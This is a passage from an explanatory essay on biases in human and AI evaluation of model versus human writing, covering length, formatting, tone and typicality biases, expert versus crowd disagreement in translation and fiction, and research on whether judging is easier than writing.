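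Their correction resembles the one for the Reddit summaries but adds a term for the difficulty of each instruction. It also assumes that the thousandth extra word matters less than the tenth, so the effect of length levels off when the difference is very large. After the correction, the concise answers won 41.9% and the detailed ones 51.6%.

Dubois and colleagues then compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. Controlling for length raised the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had favoured length more than the visitors did. The visitors may still have favoured it somewhat, and Dubois and colleagues note that internet users may focus on surface features.

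### Formatting

The same kind of regression can also include headings, bold text and lists. Chatbot Arena's operators later used this method, which they called "style control", to estimate how models would rank if their answers had similar length and formatting. Chatbot Arena's voters compare models only with each other, so their votes can't show how much formatting helps a model's answer against a person's.

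There is little evidence about how formatting alone affects people's preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a small test in which two annotators compared 30 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair in Markdown (which adds headings, bullet points and bold) and the other in plain prose. The annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, but with so few judgements the true figure could be anywhere from 44% to 70%. Four of the five AI judges chose Markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the annotators did.

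Some of this preference may be reasonable. For example, a numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow.

### Confident tone

A preference for confidence is harder to defend, because a confident answer can be wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves.

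| Tone of the answer | Share with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the tones in the reverse order, reporting the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are based on only about 60 answers per tone, so the true error rates of the three groups could be closer than they look. It is much clearer that the crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

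More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall ratings (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether raters liked answers for being assertive or thought good answers sounded more assertive. But factual errors affected the ratings much less than refusals to answer did, as one would expect if raters often missed the errors.

### Polish without knowledge

In 2023 many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such models and at first got the same impression. About 70 crowd workers compared the team's best model with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They judged around 70% of the team's model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

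The model hadn't gained any knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training on ChatGPT's conversations and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. But its style had changed a great deal. The share of its answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the model's did too 81% of the time, up from 13%.

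For one question about two machine learning methods, ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an overview, then a list of differences, then a summary. ChatGPT's list was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong.

The study doesn't establish that raters were wrong about most of the 255 answers, because the test of factual knowledge used different questions. If few of the 255 prompts needed obscure facts, the imitation model's answers may have been about as good as raters judged them to be. Gudibande and colleagues also removed the coding prompts, because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably.

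Still, the result suggests another way an SFT model could be "often competitive" with its writers. Fine-tuning teaches tone and layout quickly, so the model's answers may look like the writers' before they are as accurate. This could bring the model close to parity with its writers, but imitation gives it no obvious way to become more polished than they are. Becoming more polished would require something else, such as RLHF with raters who like polish.

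### Familiar wording

Raters may also favour text that is easy to predict. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) named this "typicality bias". As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding, people tend to prefer answers that are more probable under a base model (one that has only been pretrained), even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicted these raters' choices perfectly would learn the bias too, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it.

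Such a bias would favour models over people because the two choose words differently. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that the text people write is not the text to which a language model would assign the highest probability. People occasionally use an unexpected word or an odd example, which a model sampled at a low temperature mostly avoids.

To see how much this could matter, suppose a short answer has ten places where the writer can use either a common word, with a probability of 70%, or a rarer one, with 30%. A person who follows these frequencies uses three rare words on average. A model at a temperature of 0 uses none. Each rare word lowers the log-probability of the answer by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, so the model's answer leads by about 2.5. If raters add a tenth of that lead to the model's score, then by the Bradley–Terry formula the model wins

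$$\sigma(0.1 \times 2.5) \approx 0.56$$

of its comparisons, with no difference in quality. The tenth is invented, and nobody seems to have measured it for raters comparing models with hired writers.

The Reddit experiment allows a rough check, because Stiennon and colleagues also recorded how often raters chose the summary to which an SFT model assigned a higher probability. Raters did so about 60% of the time when both summaries came from the 1.3B SFT model, 54% when both came from the 6.7B SFT model, and 48% when both came from the 6.7B RLHF model.

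The drop to chance suggests that raters didn't simply like predictable text. More likely, the weakest model's improbable summaries often contained serious mistakes, which raters disliked for good reason, and the better models made fewer. However, every added word lowers the probability of a whole summary, so the more probable summary was usually the shorter one. A mild preference for longer summaries could therefore have hidden a mild preference for familiar ones.

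Typicality bias would probably help an RLHF model more than an SFT model like the one in Meta's check, because training on preferences has more consistently reduced variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, SFT can leave a model either less or more varied than the text it learned from, depending on the model and the data.

Recent models converge on typical answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The researchers also had 25 people judge each of a large set of answers to open-ended requests, and the raters often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models and AI judges matched the human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. All the rated answers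 came from models, so the study can't show whether raters would have preferred a person's less common metaphor to the river.

### Comparisons that include human text

Most of the evidence on these biases comes from comparing one model's answers with another's. It shows that raters can be swayed, but a bias helps models against human writers only if the models' answers have more of the quality raters favour. Hired writers can also write at length, use bullet points and sound confident.

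In Hugging Face's 2023 blog post *Can foundation models label data like humans?*, GPT-4 judged human demonstrations against answers from four small open chat models and ranked the demonstrations below three of the models. By the usual rating formula, the best model would beat the human answers about 77% of the time. Half of the demonstrations had 42 tokens or fewer.

One prompt asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*, and the human answer was "Fiction". A model called Koala wrote a paragraph about romance and magical realism, and described the heroine, Fermina Daza, as one of two men in love with "her". GPT-4 rated Koala's answer much better and praised it as more accurate. Hugging Face hired people to compare the four models but reported no human verdicts on the demonstrations, so the result is better evidence about GPT-4 than about human raters.

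Hosking and colleagues had people rate human-written reference texts alongside answers from four models. Raters who judged only overall quality gave the human texts 3.62 out of 5, in the middle of the models' range of 3.49 to 3.79. A second group, who had also been checking for errors, rated the human texts lowest, but only 0.01 below the next source. Hosking and colleagues' statement that the human texts scored lowest is true only of this second group's scores.

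Those error-checkers marked 8.3% of the human texts as factually wrong, a higher share than for any model. The human texts may have contained more errors, or they may only have sounded less certain. The experiment on tone can't settle this because it used only model answers.

Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. If they were right, style won ChatGPT some comparisons it should have lost, though it still won fewer than half overall.

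### How much of the lead is left

Only the Reddit experiment measured how much correcting for a bias changes a comparison between models and people. Controlling for length reduced the 6.7B model's lead over the posters from 0.85 to 0.62 on the log-odds scale. The remaining lead could be entirely due to bias only if the other biases together had nearly three times the effect of length.

Formatting and confident wording seem unlikely to have swayed raters much in this task. The summaries were a sentence or two long, which left little room for formatting, and raters had the original post in front of them, so they could more easily catch a confident mistake. Most of the 6.7B model's lead over the human-written summaries was probably a real difference in quality, although the human writers were Reddit users summarising their own posts for free.

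Length could much more easily explain the narrow wins over hired writers. WebGPT's answers were about a third longer than its writers', and its raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. If the model's answer had always been longer, that preference alone would have produced nearly all of the 56% win rate. If the model's answer was longer in 70% of the pairs, length would have produced a 52% win rate. These figures may overstate the bias, since some of the longer answers were presumably better. But the win rate was only six points above even, so length could still explain much of that margin. When researchers kept model and human news summaries to about the same length, raters liked them equally.

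GPT-5.5's lead over experienced professionals is much harder to explain by length or style. A win rate of around 80% is a lead of 1.39 in log-odds, about six times the effect of length on the Reddit summaries, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. OpenAI's graders also typically took over an hour, which gave them time to look past a model's style.

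## Why expert and general readers reach opposite verdicts

OpenAI's GDPval graders judged work from their own occupations, but most people who rate chat answers have no special training in what they read. That difference can reverse a result. Experts and other readers given the same texts have sometimes disagreed about whether people or machines wrote better.

### Translators and crowd workers

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly contest in which raters score the output of many translation systems. The organisers also pay professionals to translate the test texts, and the raters usually score these human translations alongside the machines'.

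Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) collected new scores for ten translations of each text from the 2020 contest, from English into German and from Chinese into English, in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Crowd workers scored each passage from 0 to 6. Six professional translators used the same scale, and six others marked individual errors instead. All the raters could see the surrounding document.

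The error-marking method deducts five points for a major error and one point for a minor one, or a tenth of a point if the minor error only concerns punctuation. It deducts 25 points for a passage too garbled to analyse. Leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" is a major error because it changes the meaning.

The table shows where the human translations ranked among the ten.

| Human translation | Original contest | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors |
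|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| German, first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English, first | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| English, second | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked three of the five human translations below at least one machine translation. The original contest ranked the second English translation even lower, last of nine. But its raters compared each English text with another human translation instead of the Chinese source, so they may have penalised it for different wording alone. The two columns that use the 0–6 scale are a fairer comparison because little differed between them except the raters.

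The crowd workers' ranking shows less bias against human translations than it seems to, because they mostly failed to tell good translations from slightly worse ones and gave almost all of them similar marks. Their average marks for the ten English translations ranged from 4.83 to 5.11, and the human translation in seventh place was only 0.08 behind the leader. For German, the gap between the best and worst translations was 0.46 points among crowd workers and 1.84 among professionals.

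The paraphrased German translation may be an exception. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as heavily as they could. Crowd workers rated the result below the best machine translation, while professionals rated it well above. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easy to check against the source. The professionals also liked the paraphrase less than the other two human versions, so the rewording probably made the translation somewhat worse.

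The professionals could also identify what was wrong with the machine translations. The machine translations into German lost 4.3 times as many points for mistranslation as the two ordinary human translations did. The one kind of error on which people did worse than the machines in both target languages was adding material that the source didn't contain. Anyone who knows the source and target languages can check such findings, so they are better evidence of a real difference in quality than an overall score.

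*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives the choice of raters as one reason to doubt a well-known 2018 result, in which bilingual crowd workers saw no significant difference between a machine's translations and a professional's.

### Human translations since 2022

Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2020, and error-marking no longer favours human translations so consistently. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that a human translation came first in five of the six language pairs that WMT's error-marking campaigns covered in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three covered in 2024. That year, the human translation from Japanese into Chinese came second, the one into Spanish came eighth, and the two into German came sixth and ninth.

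WMT's main evaluation for 2024 ranked the German and Spanish human translations much higher. Professional annotators marked errors, then gave each passage an overall score. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that human translations reached the top cluster, a group whose ranks the scores couldn't separate, in seven of 11 language pairs, including German and Spanish. So a change of method can move a human translation several places even when the raters are trained. The actual gaps may have been small, since the organisers called the best Spanish systems "close to flawless".

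Some human translations were also poor. After an automatic check gave the Hindi translation a low score, the agency that supplied it insisted it was flawless, but the annotators later placed it outside the top cluster.

In 2025 the organisers chose harder texts, and human translations reached the top cluster in only six of the 15 language pairs that had one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that vary widely by language. On a 100-point scale, the human translation into Icelandic scored 87.5 and the best machine translation 77.6, while into Russian the human translation scored 70.5 and the best machine translation 83.4. The organisers warn that the annotators' preferences for certain styles or words may have affected the results.

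They also ran a small test of that concern for Serbian. A researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 documents and gave credit for passages that departed from the source but sounded completely natural. The researcher found that the official annotators had missed some nonexistent words and marked some correct passages as wrong. About 4.2% of the words in the human translation earned this credit, compared with roughly 3.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini still came out ahead overall because it made fewer errors, so a preference for literal translation doesn't explain why the human translation lost in this case.

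People did better in the 2026 contest. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used raters' scores to rank 44 systems, and human translations written from scratch came first. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth if every passage counts equally, and second if every document does. However, people competed in only some languages, and raters scored different samples of text for different systems. The languages with translations from scratch included Icelandic and Estonian, where people had already led in 2025, so the result doesn't show that people regained a lead they had lost.

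An AI judge reversed the human raters' order of the two kinds of human work. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini searched the contest's translations for errors. On average, it ranked the corrected machine translations first and the translations from scratch in the middle. From Czech into German, where both competed, the corrected translations came first and those from scratch came fifteenth. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge either rewards polish or does not penalize translations that follow the source's structure closely. The human raters' verdict fits the second explanation better. If that explanation is right, the AI judge has much the same bias that Freitag and colleagues saw in crowd workers.

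This matters more now that fewer new human translations are available for scoring machine translation. WMT (2026) announced that any references it provided for automatic scoring that year would be machine translations that people had corrected or software had selected.

### Literary prose, and how to read an odds ratio

Unlike a translation, a paragraph of fiction has no source to check it against. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, found that experts and general readers disagreed much more sharply about fiction.

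Twenty-eight writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing imitated acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. They earned \$75 a passage and had no time limit. The 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

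The 28 writers then served as the expert readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited online. Each reader saw a human passage and an AI passage without labels and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, readers also saw the author's original passage and chose which one imitated it more closely.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. If the AI passage wins with probability $p$, its odds of winning are $p/(1-p)$, so a 75% chance gives odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, and here it divides the AI passage's odds by the human passage's. Since one passage wins whenever the other loses, the human passage's odds are $(1-p)/p$, and the ratio is

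$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 1 means parity, and anything below 1 means raters preferred the human passage. The reported ratio is the square of the odds that raters picked the AI passage, so it makes preferences look stronger than they are. The experts' ratio for quality was 0.13. Its square root is 0.36, which corresponds to an AI win rate of about 27%, not the 12% a reader might infer from 0.13. The experts picked human passages between two and three times as often as AI ones, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the preference as "six- to eight-fold".

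The table gives the AI's win rates, with the odds ratios in brackets. The second pair of columns covers models also trained on the author's books.

| Readers | Prompted, quality | Prompted, style | Fine-tuned, quality | Fine-tuned, style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts | 27% (0.13) | 29% (0.16) | 58% (1.87) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers | 57% (1.82) | 51% (1.06) | 70% (5.42) | 80% (16.65) |

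When the AI text came from prompted models, the experts clearly preferred the human prose, while the general readers mildly preferred the AI's. Other general readers seem to agree. In a blind *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

### The experts change their minds

Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. They cut the books into short passages and paired each passage with a description of its content. This is ordinary SFT with a famous novelist's prose as the demonstrations. The training data excluded the original passages that the writers had to imitate.

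After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI passages. They preferred them narrowly on quality, where the 95% range for the AI's win rate was about 52% to 64%, but on style they chose the AI about three times in four. The human passages for these authors had not changed, so the experts must have been responding to a change in the AI's writing. Among expert and general readers combined, fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate on quality for 24 of the 30 authors.

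The result is some evidence that excellent demonstrations improve a model's writing. It doesn't show that a model can write better than the people whose work it trained on, because the study compared the output of the model trained on Atwood's books with graduate writers' imitations of Atwood, not with Atwood's own writing. The model had also trained on all of her books, while the writers' instructions included 20 passages.

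The fine-tuning result also weakens the claim that experts can simply recognize AI text. That claim was plausible before fine-tuning, when Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages. The higher a passage's score, the less likely experts were to choose it, while general readers were much less sensitive to whatever the program was detecting. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged only 3% of the AI passages, and the experts' aversion disappeared.

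So the experts couldn't detect machine authorship independently of style, or at least any such ability didn't affect their choices. They may have disliked the clichés in the prompted passages, or they may have guessed from the clichés that a machine was the author, even in a blind test, and marked the passages down for that. Fine-tuning removed both the clichés and the clue they provided, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Clichés alone accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices, and the three features of style that the researchers measured accounted for about 25%, which leaves most of what put the experts off unidentified.

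### Recognising the author and preferring the text

People can prefer one text while thinking the other sounds more human. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers with answers people had posted on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Human raters preferred the AI answers in 67.4% of comparisons, even though they more often judged the real users' answers to be human-written.

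The researchers had revised those AI answers to remove excess explanation. Without this revision, models asked to write more engaging answers added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the websites, the answers with the most votes for a given question tended to have more emotional appeal, more memorable phrasing and slightly less explicit reasoning. Votes are a rough guide to what readers like because they also depend on who sees an answer, but website users don't seem to reward the thoroughness that models add when asked to be more engaging.

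None of these results shows what readers would choose if they knew who had written each text. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test this, since all their readers judged blind. They note that labeling AI books might deter buyers, but that lower prices might bring them back. Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026) reports a storytelling study whose result, judging by the headline, was not the one readers wanted.

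### Sharper eyes or a different taste

Experts might disagree with general readers because they notice real faults that others miss, or because their training has given them different tastes. The size and direction of the disagreement help distinguish these two explanations.

If general readers wanted the same things as experts but made more random mistakes, their win rates would be closer to 50% than the experts', but on the same side of it. The style judgements for the prompted models fit this fairly well, with experts at 29% and general readers at 51%. Most of the crowd workers' translation scores fit it too, since they look like the professionals' scores with less spread.

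When judging literary quality, general readers must have been responding to something they liked and the experts either disliked or cared less about. They chose the prompted AI passages 57% of the time, with a 95% range of about 55% to 59%, while the experts chose them 27% of the time. Random guessing would have put the general readers near 50%, and after fine-tuning they were further from 50% than the experts were.

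Experts agreed with each other more than general readers did. For the quality of the prompted passages, Chakrabarty and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Combined with the win rates, these values imply that two experts picked the same passage about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%. General readers therefore preferred AI only slightly, and their choices were mostly personal. Their preference is statistically clear only because 19 of them judged each of the 150 pairs.

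Experts would agree often if they were detecting real differences in quality, but a shared education could also produce high agreement. The 28 experts came from similar writing programmes and were comparing the AI's work with their peers' work. Loyalty to those peers can't have been decisive, since the experts later preferred the fine-tuned models, but a shared idea of good prose might have decided their judgments.

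The evidence from translation is stronger because two separate groups of professionals, using different methods, ranked the top five German translations in the same order. Agreement on individual passages was only moderate, and the strictest error-marker for Chinese into English deducted nearly 80% more points than the most lenient. But the groups agreed on which translations were better overall, and they based their judgments on errors that others could check.

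For fiction, both explanations are probably partly right. A phrase becomes a cliché only for someone who has read it many times, and people who study writing have read more of the sentences that models tend to produce. An expert who dislikes such a phrase is noticing something real about the text, but a general reader who enjoys it isn't making a mistake, because the phrase may still be fresh to them.

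Experts don't always prefer human work. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 35 people with teaching experience compared the opening turns of 210 pairs of maths lessons, without knowing that an AI had given one lesson in each pair. They rated the AI tutor higher than the human tutors for empathy, conciseness and guiding the student towards the answer, with no significant difference for engagement. Agreement among them was low. The AI tutor also had extra software to stop it giving wrong feedback; without it, GPT-4o sometimes gave wrong feedback. By 2026, the experienced professionals in GDPval also preferred GPT-5.5's work to their colleagues'.

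A win rate therefore depends on who the raters are as well as on the texts. If there had been one expert for every three general readers, and each had made the same number of quality comparisons between the prompted passages, the AI would have won almost exactly half of them. This would have looked like parity, even though the experts preferred the human prose nearly three times out of four.

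## Whether people judge better than they write

According to the Llama 2 report's art-critic analogy, an individual can recognise a better answer to a task than they can write themselves. If this writing–judging gap exists, a developer can train a model on a person's choices and get answers that the person could not have written.

The gap between how well people judge answers and how well they write them affects whether raters recognize good answers, and how far RLHF can improve a model beyond the people who wrote its demonstrations. It can't explain why a model trained only on demonstrations, like the one in Meta's 180-example check, writes good answers.

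To show that people judge better than they write, researchers would have to have the same person do both and measure quality without relying on that person's opinion. Suppose a writer answers 20 prompts. A month later, the same writer sees pairs of answers by equally skilled people and picks the better one in each pair. Independent experts then score all the answers. If the ones the writer picked score higher than the ones they wrote, that writer judges better than they write. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported a test like this when they compared models with hired writers, and other researchers have rarely tried it.

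### The writer who preferred the opposite style

The closest case with ordinary writing involves one of six freelance writers hired by Zhang and colleagues, who kept this writer on to judge news summaries after the others' work schedules changed. The writer's own summaries paraphrased heavily, copying about 2.5 words at a time from the article, while the model's copied about 12. Yet when rating, the writer preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this an "intriguing gap" between what people prefer when writing and when rating.

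This rater's 57% preference for the model's answers could easily be noise. Someone choosing at random in 100 pairs would pick the model at least 57 times about one time in ten, and the 95% confidence interval for the rater's true preference runs from about 47% to 67%. Raters could also call a pair equal, and the paper doesn't explain how the 57% accounts for ties.

If the preference was real, limited skill probably doesn't explain it. Copying a sentence is easier than rewording it, so the writer could have copied more if that had seemed the right way to summarise. The other five writers presumably wrote most of the human summaries in the pairs, so the 57% is weak evidence of how this writer's own work compared with the model's.

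More plausibly, people apply different standards when they write and when they judge. Professional writers learn not to copy sentences from other publications, and all six writers paraphrased although nobody had told them to. A rater doesn't have to worry about plagiarism and may even like copying, because it keeps a summary accurate.

A changed standard would still matter to developers, because a model trained on this person's summaries would learn to paraphrase, while one trained on their choices would learn to copy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human feedback may work well partly because it exploits such differences, but say this needs more analysis.

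The 28 creative writers who imitated famous authors also acted as both writers and judges. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which describes the same design, adds that all of them had teaching experience, so they were probably used to judging other people's work. They preferred the fine-tuned models' prose to their peers' 58% of the time, and in those cases they chose writing that their group had mostly not managed to produce. But their preferences were also the measure of quality, so we can't tell from this result whether they judged better than they wrote or applied a different standard when judging.

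### A test with right answers

Problems with known answers avoid that difficulty. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested 195 Americans on solving reasoning problems and grading solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems correctly. They also correctly graded 83.1% of fully sound solutions and 80.3% of those with a wrong answer and wrong reasoning. Their grading accuracy fell to 74.5% when flawed reasoning led to the right answer, and was close to chance when part of the reasoning was missing.

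People graded about as accurately as they solved, but these figures aren't on the same scale. A grader who guesses between "right" and "wrong" scores 50%, while a solver who guesses usually scores much less, so the comparison, if anything, overstates how well people grade relative to how well they solve.

Yet judging can improve the answers even if it is no more accurate than solving. Suppose people of this ability write 1,000 solutions, 808 right and 192 wrong. A grader with the accuracy above accepts about 671 of the right ones and 38 of the wrong ones. About 95% of the accepted solutions are right, compared with 81% of all 1,000.

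The calculation leaves out correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. It also assumes that graders would catch their peers' mistakes as often as they caught the errors in the study. They might not, because someone who would make a particular mistake is also likely to overlook it in someone else's work.

### Why checking can be easier than writing

A person writing a limerick about tax law has to find five lines that scan, rhyme and make a joke, but a person judging one only has to read it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes this difference to search, since only the writer has to look through a vast number of possible texts.

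In principle, anyone who can check an answer can also produce one by proposing candidates and checking each in turn, but this search can take much longer than a single check. The P versus NP problem in computer science is the question of whether every problem with a quick and exact check can also be solved quickly, without such a search.

There is no exact way to check the quality of prose, so people can only judge it approximately. *Rubric Curriculum RL* points out that choosing an answer this way raises the expected quality of the result but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. It also suggests, in what it calls an informal argument, that the gap between judging and writing is wider for creative work because a writer has to avoid familiar solutions without losing quality.

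Comparing two answers requires even less knowledge than judging one on its own. A rater can choose between two shopping lists for stuffed zucchini without knowing the ideal list, as long as they notice one decisive difference, such as one list including zucchini pulp, which comes from the zucchini already on the list.

Comparing also takes less time, though that doesn't show that the judgements are good. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that comparisons were about twice as fast as demonstrations excluding reading time, but only about 40% faster including it. The researchers therefore collected about three comparisons per passage, which cut the time to 1.8 minutes per comparison, against 6.5 minutes per demonstration. However, a comparison yields less than one bit of information, while a demonstration may yield thousands of bits.

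### Measuring the gap in models

Researchers have studied the question much more closely in language models, which can write and judge thousands of answers cheaply. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation–verification gap as the improvement that comes from letting a judge filter a writer's answers:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers that model $f$ writes. Model $g$ gives each answer a score, $\hat{u}_g$, and the rule $w$ turns scores into weights, for example 1 for answers to keep and 0 for the rest. The first term is the average quality after this weighting. The same model can write and score the answers, in which case the gap measures how much the average quality improves when the model's own scores set the weights.

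This puts writing and judging on one scale, unlike the raw percentages for human solvers and graders. In the calculation above, filtering raised accuracy from 81% to 95%, a gap of about 14 points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible, here about 14 points out of 19, or about 72%.

In the main experiment, models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families wrote 128 answers to each of several thousand maths problems and then judged those answers. The smallest models solved some of the problems but were too weak at judging to gain anything from it. Among larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, at least when the model reasoned before giving a score.

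The gap also widened when a stronger judge assessed the same writer's work. It narrowed when the writer was stronger and the judge stayed the same, because a stronger writer's remaining errors are harder to spot.

On Natural Questions, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, but filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size. Song and colleagues reason that a model that hasn't learned a fact can't identify the correct answer either.

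The other task was sudoku, which is hard to solve but easy to check. On four-by-four grids, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%. The smaller Qwen-2 models did not improve, perhaps because their training text included plenty of maths marking but very little sudoku marking.

Later tests on models have had mixed results. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved open-ended problems in advanced mathematics and then checked their own steps. Each model's judgments were correct more often than its steps were. Approving every step would have made the two rates equal, so each model must have caught some of its own errors.

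But *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports that models of that time often produced better text and images than people did, yet were worse than people at telling good ones from bad. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, reasoning models were also much worse at judging solutions than at solving problems, a far bigger gap than the human participants showed.

### Why a judge may be easier to train

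A second line of work concerns how easily a model can learn to judge. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine why RLHF with a separate reward model usually works better than training the chat model directly on raters' choices, with a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). A reward model can't contain more information about raters' preferences than the choices it learned from, and Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both methods lead to the same model.

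One experiment compared two methods of training a model to summarize Reddit posts. Both started from the same SFT model and used the same preference comparisons. The first method applied DPO directly to the raters' choices. The second trained a reward model on those choices, used it to rank 25 new summaries per post, and applied DPO to the best and worst. The second method's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher, and the advantage stayed about the same with only part of the data.

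Their explanation is a generation–verification gap, but they define the term differently from Song and colleagues. They say a task has a gap if the rule for judging answers is simpler than the rule for producing the best ones. In their example of a maze, a model judging a route only has to learn that the route must reach the exit without crossing a wall. To find the route, it has to learn which way to turn at every point. A simpler rule takes fewer examples to learn, and reinforcement learning can then search for answers that satisfy it.

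If that is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as complicated as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They cut the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan, and the reward model then added about one point at most. They also replaced preferences with a score that counts how many words of a human reference text appear in the summary in the same order, and the reward model then added nothing. To predict that score, a judge would have to know the reference texts, and anyone who knew them could copy them out.

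They also found that a much smaller reward model picked summaries about as well as one the size of the summarising model, as one would expect if judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others they tested.

Both papers measure models, so their numbers don't apply to people. Swamy and colleagues used the same rater choices for both training methods, so the advantage came entirely from how models learn. RLHF could therefore benefit from a model's ability to judge better than it writes, even if no rater judged better than they wrote.

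The structure of the tasks does carry over. A limerick takes more searching to write than to judge, whoever is doing it. Song and colleagues' finding about strong writers probably carries over too, so as models improve, raters will find the remaining errors harder to see. Facts may be different if raters look up doubtful claims, because checking one claim is usually quicker than researching a whole answer.

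### Flaws that raters miss

People can be poor at finding errors even in a task they can do well. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's contractors look for flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some summaries contained a flaw that another contractor had hidden. People working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, though they had no time limit and were supposed to find nearly everything wrong with the summary.

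Other contractors, who also saw eight criticisms written by a model, found the hidden flaw 45% of the time. With this help, people found something to criticise in 78% of model-written summaries, up from 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The help doesn't seem to have made people less careful about which criticisms they accepted, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it.

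These flaws were deliberately hard to find, so accidental ones may be easier to spot. Still, a contractor writing an honest summary would seldom make such an error, while other contractors missed it nearly three times out of four. Saunders and colleagues write that "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them" to explain why a model might catch its own mistakes, but they acknowledge in their list of limitations that evaluating isn't always easier than generating.

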